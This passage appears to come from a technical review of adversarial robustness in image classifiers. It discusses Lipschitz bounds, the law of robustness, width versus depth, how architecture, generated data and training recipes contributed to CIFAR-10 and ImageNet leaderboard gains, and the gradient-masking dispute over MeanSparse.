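The measurement is better evidence than the proof. The proof gives only an upper bound on how steep the gradient could be, and the real gradient may be far less steep. The proof also assumes that the weights stay very close to their starting values and that the perturbation is smaller than a constant divided by H⁶(log m)³, where H is the depth and m is the width. With 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the result covers only perturbations vastly smaller than those in any real attack. The bound also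 gives no reason to prefer width over depth, or the reverse, because both enter it in the same way.

A more basic problem with judging robustness by the Lipschitz constant alone is that robustness also depends on the gaps between class scores. Suppose the network's highest class score exceeds the next by M, and no gap between two scores changes by more than K per unit of perturbation. Then no perturbation smaller than M/K can change the prediction. A wide network may have both steeper gradients and larger gaps, so a larger K need not make it less robust. For example, multiplying all its scores by ten would multiply both M and K by ten, leaving M/K and every prediction unchanged.

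Between similar networks, a smaller Lipschitz constant can still indicate greater robustness. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compared an ordinarily trained network with one trained to keep its gradients small. At every perturbation size tested, the second network had smaller local Lipschitz estimates and failed less often under attack. The experiment compared training methods, so it does not show the effect of network size.

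### The law of robustness

The best-known theoretical argument for large networks comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They proved that a network that fits noisy data needs a great many parameters if its output is to change slowly. For n training points with d input values each, and a network f with p parameters, the law states

Lip(f) ≥ C · √(nd / p)

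Here Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant for ordinary Euclidean distance, and d is the input dimension, not the network's depth. C hides logarithmic factors and depends on the amount of noise and on how closely the network fits. The law holds with high probability under these conditions:

- the labels contain some randomness that the inputs cannot predict, and the network's squared error on the training data is below that noise level;
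- the parameters are of limited size, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly;
- the inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.

Isoperimetry means that any slowly changing function of the inputs stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property.

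This simplified argument ignores constants and assumes random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the outputs of a function with Lipschitz constant K cluster so tightly that it can't often produce both +1 and −1. At least one of these values has probability at most exp(−d/K²), so the function fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/K²). A network with p bounded parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/K²), which is negligible unless p is at least about nd/K². Fitting the labels therefore requires K to be at least about √(nd/p).

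Fitting n points in d dimensions takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow takes about nd.

### The law applied to CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | nd / p | √(nd / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 4.2 | 2.05 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

WRN-28-10 has about 0.25nd parameters, and WRN-70-16 has 1.7nd. This comparison is only an illustration and doesn't show that the threshold for robustness lies between the two. The law gives only an order of magnitude, and its hidden factors could easily change the estimate by more than the difference between these networks. The law also uses Euclidean distance, whereas the usual attack limits the change to each pixel value.

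The biggest uncertainty is d. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke hoped that a smaller effective dimension could replace d, and called their comparison with real data "highly speculative". For ImageNet, they took 14 million images and an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values, which gave 10 to 100 billion parameters. They also cited an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which would give 560 million parameters. However, they warned that the scale of the data can make the relevant dimension larger. The thousand-class version of ImageNet normally used in adversarial training has about 1.3 million training images, which lowers either estimate about tenfold.

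### How the law fares against trained networks

Taken literally, the law implies that fitting more data with the same network requires steeper gradients. When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images to the training of WRN-28-10, √(nd/p) rose from 2.05 to 6.8, yet robust accuracy improved by 7.61 points. The law can still hold, because it concerns only how closely a network fits its training data. With more images, the network may fit each one less closely and generalize better to new ones. But researchers want to predict robust accuracy on new images, which the law does not cover. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the law and this accuracy an open problem. They also noted that early stopping could avoid the law's conclusion by ending training before the network fits the noise.

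Removing parameters can also improve robustness. Hanxun Huang and colleagues made WRN-34-10 more robust by narrowing its last stage, even though this raised √(nd/p) from 1.8 to 3.0. The result is consistent with the lower bound, which rules out very smooth small networks but doesn't guarantee that a larger network will be smooth.

Smooth solutions exist at about the size the law requires. Bubeck and Sellke built one by placing a gentle bump at each training point, with the height of its label, which takes n(d + 1) parameters. But training may not find such a solution. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, describes work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified models. Random-features models, which train only the output weights of a network whose first layer is random, were not robust at any size. Models that approximate a network by its behaviour near its starting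 weights became robust once p was about nd, the size the law requires, if their activation function was symmetric around zero. So even in these simple models, size alone is not enough, and the activation function can matter.

Bubeck and Sellke showed that depth has almost no advantage over width in this law if the layers do not amplify their inputs too much in total, which is usually desirable anyway. The law then depends on the number of parameters, wherever they are in the network. Without that condition, their general argument gives √(nd/(Dp)) for a network with D layers, so more layers with the same number of parameters would allow a smoother fit.

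### Newer versions of the law

The law's bound depends heavily on the assumption of isoperimetry. According to Peter, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains √(n/p), without the factor d. For WRN-28-10, this lowers the bound from 2.05 to 0.04, which is too small to be useful.

Peter's theorem keeps the factor d under a weaker assumption that allows extreme inputs to be more common, but it requires the number of parameters times a logarithm to be at most 61n. The logarithm is at least 3.9, so on CIFAR-10 the full result covers networks of up to about 790,000 parameters. WRN-28-10 has 46 times as many. A weaker bound applies to larger networks, and Peter showed by example that some weakening is unavoidable when the network is large enough.

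*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units and n training points, the bound is of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. A smooth fit therefore needs roughly one unit per training point. The proof relies on the kinks that ReLU units create, so it does not extend directly to smooth activation functions such as SiLU. The result doesn't extend to deep networks either, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unlimited weights that violate the law.

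### Good width, bad depth

*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) treated width and depth separately. Its subtitle describes width as good, depth as bad and initialisation as ugly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues studied fully connected ReLU networks and measured how much a small random perturbation of the input changes the output on average. They called this "perturbation stability" too, but here a larger value means a less stable network, so "sensitivity" is a clearer name.

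Most of their results assume lazy training, in which the weights hardly move from their random starting values. Under He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, the sensitivity of a network with L layers, m units per layer, d inputs and o outputs is at most of order

√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

As the width m grows, the square root in the first term raises the bound until m = L³/2, where L is the depth. Beyond that point, the exponential lowers the bound towards a constant. Greater depth raises the bound unless the network is so wide that the first term is negligible.

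For a 28-layer network, the turning point is at about 11,000 units. The widest layers of WRN-28-10 have 640 channels. If we loosely count channels as units, this network is far below the turning point, where extra width makes the bound worse. "Good width" would then apply only to networks far wider than those anyone trains for robustness.

With LeCun initialisation, which starts with smaller weights, Zhu and colleagues found that depth has the opposite effect. The whole bound shrinks by a factor of √2 with each additional layer, or about 8,000 times over 28 layers. This is largely a matter of scale, so it isn't a strong case for depth. An untrained LeCun network is a He network with every weight divided by √2. Because the networks in this theory have no bias terms, dividing the weights divides all the output scores by the same number, so the two networks make the same decision on every image,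 attacked or not.

In wide residual networks, batch normalisation also removes most of the difference between the two initialisations. None of these proofs about initialisation includes batch normalisation, but *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) studies how it affects Lipschitz constants in deep networks.

Zhu and colleagues tested their bounds on fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers, trained on MNIST without adversarial examples. As predicted, sensitivity rose and then fell with width, and depth raised it with He initialisation and lowered it with LeCun. But they measured average sensitivity, as in their theory, rather than robust accuracy. For a linear function with 3,072 inputs, the worst perturbation of a given length changes the output about 70 times as much as a typical random one. Adversarial training targets those worst directions, so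 it could change the ranking of networks that differ in average sensitivity. Outside lazy training, their results cover only the early part of training in networks with very small initial weights and one hidden layer. Width always helped in that setting, but the effect of depth can't be studied with only one hidden layer.

### Theory and small tests with adversarial training

A few proofs cover adversarial training itself. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) showed that a sufficiently wide network gets close to the lowest possible training loss under attack, and that learning robustly requires more capacity. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, this loss becomes small in a reasonable time if the classes are clearly separated. Both results are consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding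 that very small networks fail to learn under attack. Neither proof covers how well the network resists attacks on new images, and robust overfitting shows that this resistance can be poor even when the training loss under attack is low. Hassani and Javanmard, whose work Zhu and colleagues cite, found that excess parameters hurt robustness in adversarially trained random-features models.

Two small experiments from 2026 varied depth directly. In one, Chu (*Concave Certificates*, 2026) trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with one-step attacks. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width or depth, although some older theoretical bounds predict that it should. This suggests those bounds are too pessimistic, but we can infer little about robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from such simple images and weak attacks.

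elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested about 2,200 configurations of networks that detect intrusions from traffic data. Attacks succeeded more often as the number of hidden layers rose from one to five. Most of these networks had no adversarial training, so the result fits Zhu and colleagues' picture of depth under He initialisation better than it fits the residual networks in which depth helped. The shallow network that beat adversarially trained deep ones also used 30 input features while its rivals used all 123. ReLU did better than tanh and ELU here, and elShehaby and Matrawy attributed this to gradient masking. If they are right, a gradient-free attack might have erased part of ReLU's lead.

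## How much leaderboard progress comes from architecture?

Between 2019 and 2024, the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained without extra real images rose from about 53% to 73.71%. Architecture probably contributed between a tenth and a fifth of that rise, mostly through larger networks. Most of the rest came from generated training images and the computation needed to use them.

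These shares are rough because improvements interact. If two changes correct the same weakness, their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains, so whichever is added second looks less useful.

### Why the gains do not add up

Shihua Huang and colleagues built RobustResNet-A1 by combining the depths and widths of their WRN-A1 with a new residual block. Like WRN-A1, it matches WRN-28-10 in FLOPs but has about half the parameters. They trained RobustResNet-A1 and WRN-28-10 with three losses under their basic recipe and tested them with 40 steps of the C&W attack.

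| Training loss | WRN-28-10 | RobustResNet-A1 | Gain from architecture, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 50.97% | 56.06% | 5.09 |
| TRADES | 53.15% | 55.72% | 2.57 |
| MART | 52.88% | 54.42% | 1.54 |

Switching from WRN-28-10 with PGD adversarial training to RobustResNet-A1 with TRADES raises robust accuracy by 4.75 points. Architecture's share of that gain depends on the order of the changes. If the loss changes first, it adds 2.18 points and the architecture then adds 2.57, or 54% of the total gain. If the architecture changes first, it adds 5.09 points, or 107% of the total, and the new loss then lowers accuracy by 0.34.

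Averaging each change's gain over the two orders gives 3.83 points for architecture and 0.92 for the loss. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and the shares always sum to the total gain. It is only a convention for dividing credit, and it requires a result for every combination of changes, while a leaderboard usually has results for only one sequence of changes.

The interaction also appeared at the next two network sizes, where the new architecture again gained most under PGD adversarial training (5.63 and 4.65 points) and least under MART (2.40 and 2.20).

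The researchers ran AutoAttack on these networks only after TRADES training, where WRN-28-10 reached 51.66% and RobustResNet-A1 reached 54.42%. That difference of 2.76 points is more than twice the 1.11 points that Gowal and colleagues gained on WRN-28-10 by replacing PGD adversarial training with TRADES. With a basic training recipe, architecture can therefore matter more than the choice of loss. A poor architecture can also lower accuracy substantially. RobNet-large-v2, which came from an automated architecture search, has about the same FLOPs as the other two networks but reached only 47.48%.

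### How much comes from the block?

The new block differs from the usual one in four ways. Huang and colleagues made these changes one after another in a network with the depth and width of WRN-70-16, then changed the depth and width as well. All the networks in the table use about 39 billion FLOPs.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (C&W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, basic block | 267 | 85.51% | 54.52% |
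| Bottleneck block | 265 | 85.47% | 55.07% |
| + parallel groups of channels | 265 | 85.47% | 55.53% |
| + groups linked in sequence | 262 | 86.29% | 56.94% |
| + channel reweighting with a skip connection | 270 | 86.55% | 57.78% |
| + new depths and widths (RobustResNet-A4) | 147 | 87.10% | 57.90% |

A bottleneck block reduces the number of channels before its 3 × 3 convolution and increases it afterwards. The next two changes split that convolution into groups of channels. The first processes the groups in parallel, and the second feeds the output of one group into the next. The last change multiplies each channel by a learned factor that depends on the whole image.

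In this order, the block accounts for 3.26 of the 3.38 points and the new depths and widths for only 0.12, though they also nearly halve the number of parameters. The scaling rule adds much more when it is applied first. The researchers estimate that, under AutoAttack, the block alone gains about 3 points, better depths and widths alone about 2.5, and both together a little over 3.5. Whichever change comes second therefore adds only 0.5 to 1 point. Averaged over both orders, the block contributes about 2 points and the depths and widths about 1.5.

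A component's effect also depends on the rest of the block. Splitting the convolution into parallel groups helped the bottleneck block but harmed the basic one. Ordinary channel reweighting, which is common in networks for clean images, lowered robust accuracy by 0.55 points. With a skip connection around it, the same component raised robust accuracy by up to 0.98 points. The researchers suspect that without the skip connection, the reweighting suppresses or amplifies some channels too much.

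### Recipes and network size in 2020

The sum of the gains from separate changes is sometimes close to the gain from making them together. Gowal and colleagues first changed one setting at a time in a WRN-28-10, then combined the changes that helped. The table lists how much each change in their final recipe raised robust accuracy on its own.

| Single change | Without extra data, in points | With 500,000 extra images, in points |
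|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of PGD adversarial training | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| 512 images per update instead of 128 | +0.88 | not applicable |
| 70% extra images in each batch instead of 50% | not applicable | +0.95 |

Without extra data, the separate gains sum to 4.00 points, and the combined recipe raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-20 by 3.91. With extra data, the separate gains sum to 3.85 points, and the combined recipe raised that of a WRN-28-10 by 4.35. The close agreement is partly luck, because the experiments differed in other ways. Without extra data, the separate gains were measured on a smaller network than the combined gain. With extra data, the combined recipe also used a different learning-rate schedule and may have used better extra images.

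A cosine learning rate schedule can help or harm. Lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve, instead of in two sudden cuts, lowered the score of WRN-28-10 by 3.31 points without extra data and by 0.54 points with it. The same schedule raised the score of a WRN-70-16 with weight averaging and extra data by 0.24 points.

The combined recipe set new records under AutoAttack, both at the size of the previous best network and with the larger WRN-70-16:

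| Setting | Previous best | New recipe, same size | New recipe, WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra data | 53.74% (WRN-34-20) | 56.86% | 57.20% |
| With extra data | 59.53% (WRN-28-10) | 62.80% | 65.88% |

At equal size, the new recipe gained a little over three points in both settings. The larger network, WRN-70-16, then added 0.34 points without extra data and 3.08 with it. The networks grew by very different amounts, which is enough to explain the gap, so these results don't show that size helps only when there is plenty of data. WRN-70-16 has 1.4 times as many parameters as WRN-34-20, the smaller network used without extra data, and 7.3 times as many as WRN-28-10, the one used with it. The scaling law fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues predicts gains of about 0.4 and 2.9 points for these two increases.

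Network size accounts for a tenth of the record's rise without extra data and almost half of its rise with extra data. The gains at equal size include the effect of the SiLU activation function, so they don't come from training alone. The larger of these gains also comes partly from the choice of extra images, not just the loss and the optimiser. When Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-70-16 on the extra images that an earlier group had selected, it was 0.81 points less robust than with their own selection.

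### Better training leaves less for architecture to add

The advantage of a better architecture has shrunk as training recipes and data have improved. The table compares RobustResNets with wide residual networks of similar FLOPs under AutoAttack. The last row shows Peng and colleagues' redesigned WRN-70-16.

| Training | Standard network | Redesigned network | Gain in points | Errors under attack removed |
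|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe | WRN-28-10, 51.66% | RobustResNet-A1, 54.42% | 2.76 | 5.7% |
| Stronger recipe | WRN-28-10, 57.50% | RobustResNet-A1, 59.39% | 1.89 | 4.4% |
| Stronger recipe, 500,000 extra images | WRN-28-10, 62.80% | RobustResNet-A1, 63.70% | 0.90 | 2.4% |
| Basic recipe | WRN-70-16, 52.80% | RobustResNet-A4, 56.29% | 3.49 | 7.4% |
| Stronger recipe | WRN-70-16, 60.07% | RobustResNet-A4, 61.10% | 1.03 | 2.6% |
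| 50 million generated images | WRN-70-16, 70.69% | Redesigned WRN-70-16, 71.07% | 0.38 | 1.3% |

More accurate networks have fewer errors left to remove, but this does not explain the trend, because the share of errors removed also falls.

Only the comparisons under the basic recipe use two networks trained by the same group. In the others, the standard network's score comes from an earlier paper with a slightly different recipe. Huang and colleagues designed the RobustResNets with ReLU, while the 62.80% network of Gowal and colleagues uses SiLU, which tends to do better under stronger recipes. A RobustResNet with SiLU might have a larger lead. The decline is still steep enough that the gain from the basic recipe is a poor guide to what a new design would add at the top of the leaderboard.

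### What generated images contributed

The largest gains since 2020 came from training on images made by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept the standard wide residual networks with SiLU, TRADES and weight averaging. It mainly replaced the diffusion model others had used with a newer one, whose images were closer to real CIFAR-10 images (an FID of about 1.8 instead of 3.3).

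Their tables contain many pairs of networks that differ in only one or two respects. All scores below are for AutoAttack, and an epoch means 50,000 training images, real or generated.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | one million older generated images | 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.47 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | 100 million older generated images | 63.38% | 66.11% | 2.73 |
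| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | one million newer generated images | 63.35% | 65.54% | 2.19 |
| No generated images to one million | WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 54.37% | 63.35% | 8.98 |
| One million generated images to 50 million | WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 63.35% | 64.53% | 1.18 |
| 400 epochs to 2,400 | WRN-28-10, 20 million images | 63.69% | 67.31% | 3.62 |
| 128 images per update to 2,048 | WRN-28-10, 5 million images | 63.90% | 65.50% | 1.60 |
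| TRADES penalty weight from 2 to 5 | WRN-28-10, one million images | 62.32% | 63.35% | 1.03 |
| Older diffusion model to newer one | WRN-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 66.11% | 70.69% | 4.58 |

Adding a million generated images raised robust accuracy by 8.98 points, more than any other change in the table and more than twice as much as any increase in network size. The extra images did not lengthen training, because each epoch still contained 50,000 images. Chance can't explain a gain of this size, since robust accuracy varied by only 0.12 points when Wang and colleagues trained the 63.35% network five times.

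Increasing the number of generated images from one million to 50 million gained much less, because the training program draws only about 14 to 16 million generated images in 400 epochs and most of a 50-million set goes unused. Larger sets therefore need longer training, but longer training also depends on the generated images. Without them, doubling the training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, even with early stopping. With 20 million, the same change raised it from 63.69% to 65.66%, so it makes little sense to credit that gain to data or computation alone.

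The last pair in the table is the fairest test of image quality at the top of the leaderboard, since both networks trained for 2,000 epochs with the same batch size. The newer images added 4.58 points, although there were half as many of them. But the newer diffusion model also generated each image for a chosen class, while a classifier labelled the older model's images afterwards. In a separate test with the newer model, choosing the class in advance added 0.90 points. Class-conditional images with an FID of 2.48 beat unconditional ones with a better FID of 1.96, by 62.81% to 62.45%. Accurate labels, or a better balance between the classes, therefore seem to matter as well as realism.

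Better training can also make up for a smaller network. The WRN-28-10 that reached 67.31% in 2023 is more robust than the 2021 record holder, a WRN-70-16 that reached 66.11% with seven times as many parameters.

### MeanSparse and the disputed record

One record came from changing the network after training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took networks from the top of the leaderboard, froze their weights and inserted a simple operation before each activation function:

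output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ kσ, otherwise a

Here a is the value about to enter the activation function, μ and σ are its channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set, and k sets the width of the band. Values within this band around the mean become the mean, and other values pass through unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

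The operation raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 points. It also raised Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 from 70.69% to 71.41%, putting that network ahead of Peng and colleagues' redesigned one.

These comparisons are matched, since the weights are identical before and after, but they are vulnerable to gradient masking. A unit's output is constant inside the band, so its gradient there is zero, and the output jumps at the edges. An attack that follows gradients gets no signal from a unit inside the band, even though a large enough change to the image could push the unit out of it. ReLU causes a milder version of this problem at zero.

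Amini and colleagues acknowledged the masking. They reported that the modified networks also did better against gradient-free attacks, and that an attack tailored to the operation lowered robust accuracy only slightly. But a stronger attack later reduced the record score from 75.28% to 73.10%. RobustBench accepts attacks from outside researchers so that defences can't succeed just by resisting AutoAttack.

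The lower score is 0.61 points below the AutoAttack score of the unmodified network. The stronger attack might lower that network's score a little too, so the operation could still have some benefit. But there is no good reason to count the original 1.57 points as progress.

### Dividing up the CIFAR-10 record

The scores above and a few earlier ones show how the record has risen for networks that use no real images beyond CIFAR-10. Two of the increases come from Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), who used stronger data augmentation and then added a million generated images. The next comes from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), by much the same group. The table starts with the WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES and leaves out MeanSparse.

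| Year | Network | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Gain in points | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WRN-34-10 | 53.08% | | |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 57.20% | 4.12 | larger network, SiLU, weight averaging, larger batches |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 60.07% | 2.87 | stronger data augmentation |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 4.13 | one million generated images |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 66.11% | 1.91 | 100 million generated images, longer training |
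| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | 4.58 | better generated images |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 3.02 | more and better images, more computation, 37% more parameters |

The total rise is 20.63 points. Four of the six steps, which consist mainly of generated images and longer training, add up to 13.64 points. By the scaling law, the slightly larger network in the last step accounts for about 0.35 of these. The remaining 13.29 points are nearly two thirds of the total, and stronger augmentation contributed another 14%.

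The step from 2019 to 2020 is harder to divide because it combines changes in architecture and training. If the whole step is credited to architecture, architecture's total is 4.47 points, or 22% of the rise. Subtracting the separate gains from weight averaging (1.41 points) and larger batches (0.88 points) lowers that total to 2.18 points, or 11%. SiLU's separate gain of 0.60 to 1.13 points is 3% to 5% of the rise, and size accounts for most of the rest of architecture's share.

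| Source of progress, 2019 to 2024 | Points | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images and the computation to use them | about 13.3 | 64% |
| Data augmentation | about 2.9 | 14% |
| Architecture, including size and SiLU | 2.2 to 4.5 | 11–22% |
| Weight averaging and larger batches | 0 to 2.3 | 0–11% |

A different calculation supports this division. The 2023 WRN-28-10 (67.31%) has fewer parameters than the 2019 WRN-34-10 but is 14.23 points more robust. About 69% of the rise was therefore possible without a larger network, though SiLU contributed a little of it.

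Architecture's share of the progress depends on the starting network. The WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the TRADES network, which has the same depth and width, scores nine points higher. If we start from the earlier network, those nine points count as progress from training, and architecture's share falls to between 7% and 15%.

The loss function hardly appears in the table because the earliest entry already used TRADES, and every later entry either uses it or builds on a recipe that does. The weight of the TRADES penalty also makes little difference. In tests by Wang and colleagues, weights from 3 to 8 gave results within about a third of a point of one another.

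Architecture's share of the progress is also low because the top groups rarely changed their networks' design. They kept the ordinary residual block and equal stages, so they gained nothing from better blocks or a smaller last stage. The one exception was Peng and colleagues' redesigned WRN-70-16, which briefly held the record at 71.07%.

The WRN-94-16 from 2024 was still first on the main CIFAR-10 list that Bunzel analysed in 2026. Recent work continues to use diffusion models to improve results. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses them to guide the classifier's training as well as to generate images. During adversarial training, the classifier also learns to match its internal features to those of a diffusion model, which consistently improved results across several datasets. This changes the training objective, but the classifier's architecture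 can stay the same.

### ImageNet

Architecture seems to matter more on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues fully redesigned ResNet-50, including a switch to SiLU, and raised its accuracy under PGD-10 by 9.06 points. They used the same fast training recipe throughout, so the whole gain came from architecture. ImageNet also has over a million real training images, so there may be less to gain from generated ones.

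The leaderboard itself is weaker evidence, because the top ImageNet entries differ in nearly every way. Amini and colleagues started from three of them. Two, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, came from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Swin-L is a large transformer with 78.92% clean accuracy and 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-L is a convolutional network that borrows many features from transformers. The third entry is a wide residual network from Peng and colleagues.

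| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack's PGD on cross-entropy only) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 60.28% |
| Redesigned wide residual network | 73.58% | 52.24% |

ConvNeXt-L is eight points more robust, but we cannot attribute the gap to any one feature. ConvNeXt uses GELU, larger convolution filters, a different kind of normalisation and fewer activation functions per block, and the two groups also used different training recipes. ConvNeXt-L ranked only two places below Swin-L, a transformer, so convolutional networks can also do well.

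The activation function could explain a good part of such gaps, since GELU alone let a ResNet-50 catch up with a transformer in the controlled test by Bai and colleagues. Those networks were much smaller and less robust than the current leaders, so GELU may matter less at the top of the leaderboard.

Amini and colleagues also applied MeanSparse to Swin-L and raised its robust accuracy to 62.12%. The operation is the same as on CIFAR-10, so the score warrants the same caution until someone tests it with an equally strong attack.

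### Can a search isolate architecture by leaving out adversarial training?

Some researchers have tried to measure what architecture alone contributes. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) argued in *NERO-Net* that adversarial training hides the role of architecture, so they searched for networks that resist attack after ordinary training. Their program repeatedly altered a network's layers and connections, trained each new version on clean CIFAR-10 images, and kept the one with the best score. The score combined clean accuracy with accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method. A stronger attack would have reduced almost every candidate's accuracy to near zero, leaving the program little basis for choosing between them.

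The search started from NSGA-Net, a small network from earlier work. The researchers trained NSGA-Net and the best evolved network ten times each, with and without adversarial training. Their paper gives accuracy under attack as a share of the images the network classified correctly before the attack. The table converts these figures to shares of all test images.

| Training and test | NSGA-Net | Evolved network |
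|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean accuracy | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Ordinary training, single-step attack | 37.97% | 44.76% |
| Ordinary training, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, clean accuracy | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack | about 40.0% | 33.96% |

The evolved network was nearly seven points better than the network it started from against the attack used in the search, but PGD-20 defeated both. After adversarial training, the evolved network was six points less robust than the starting network, despite having about eight times as many parameters.

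Valentim and colleagues suggested that the adversarial training recipe suited the smaller network better, and that the larger one needed longer training or different settings. This is plausible, given how much training recipes have changed the results of other comparisons. After adversarial training, the evolved network was also clearly better against an attack that limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. It classified about 60% of all test images correctly under this attack, compared with about 52% for NSGA-Net.

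Still, the reversal under AutoAttack is evidence against using ordinary training to find architectures for adversarial training. Some networks may have done well against the single-step attack because their gradients were misleading over one large step, which does not help against PGD. How much an architecture contributes to robustness also depends on how the network is trained. The advantage of RobustResNet-A1 varied widely when only the adversarial loss changed, and leaving out adversarial training is a larger change.
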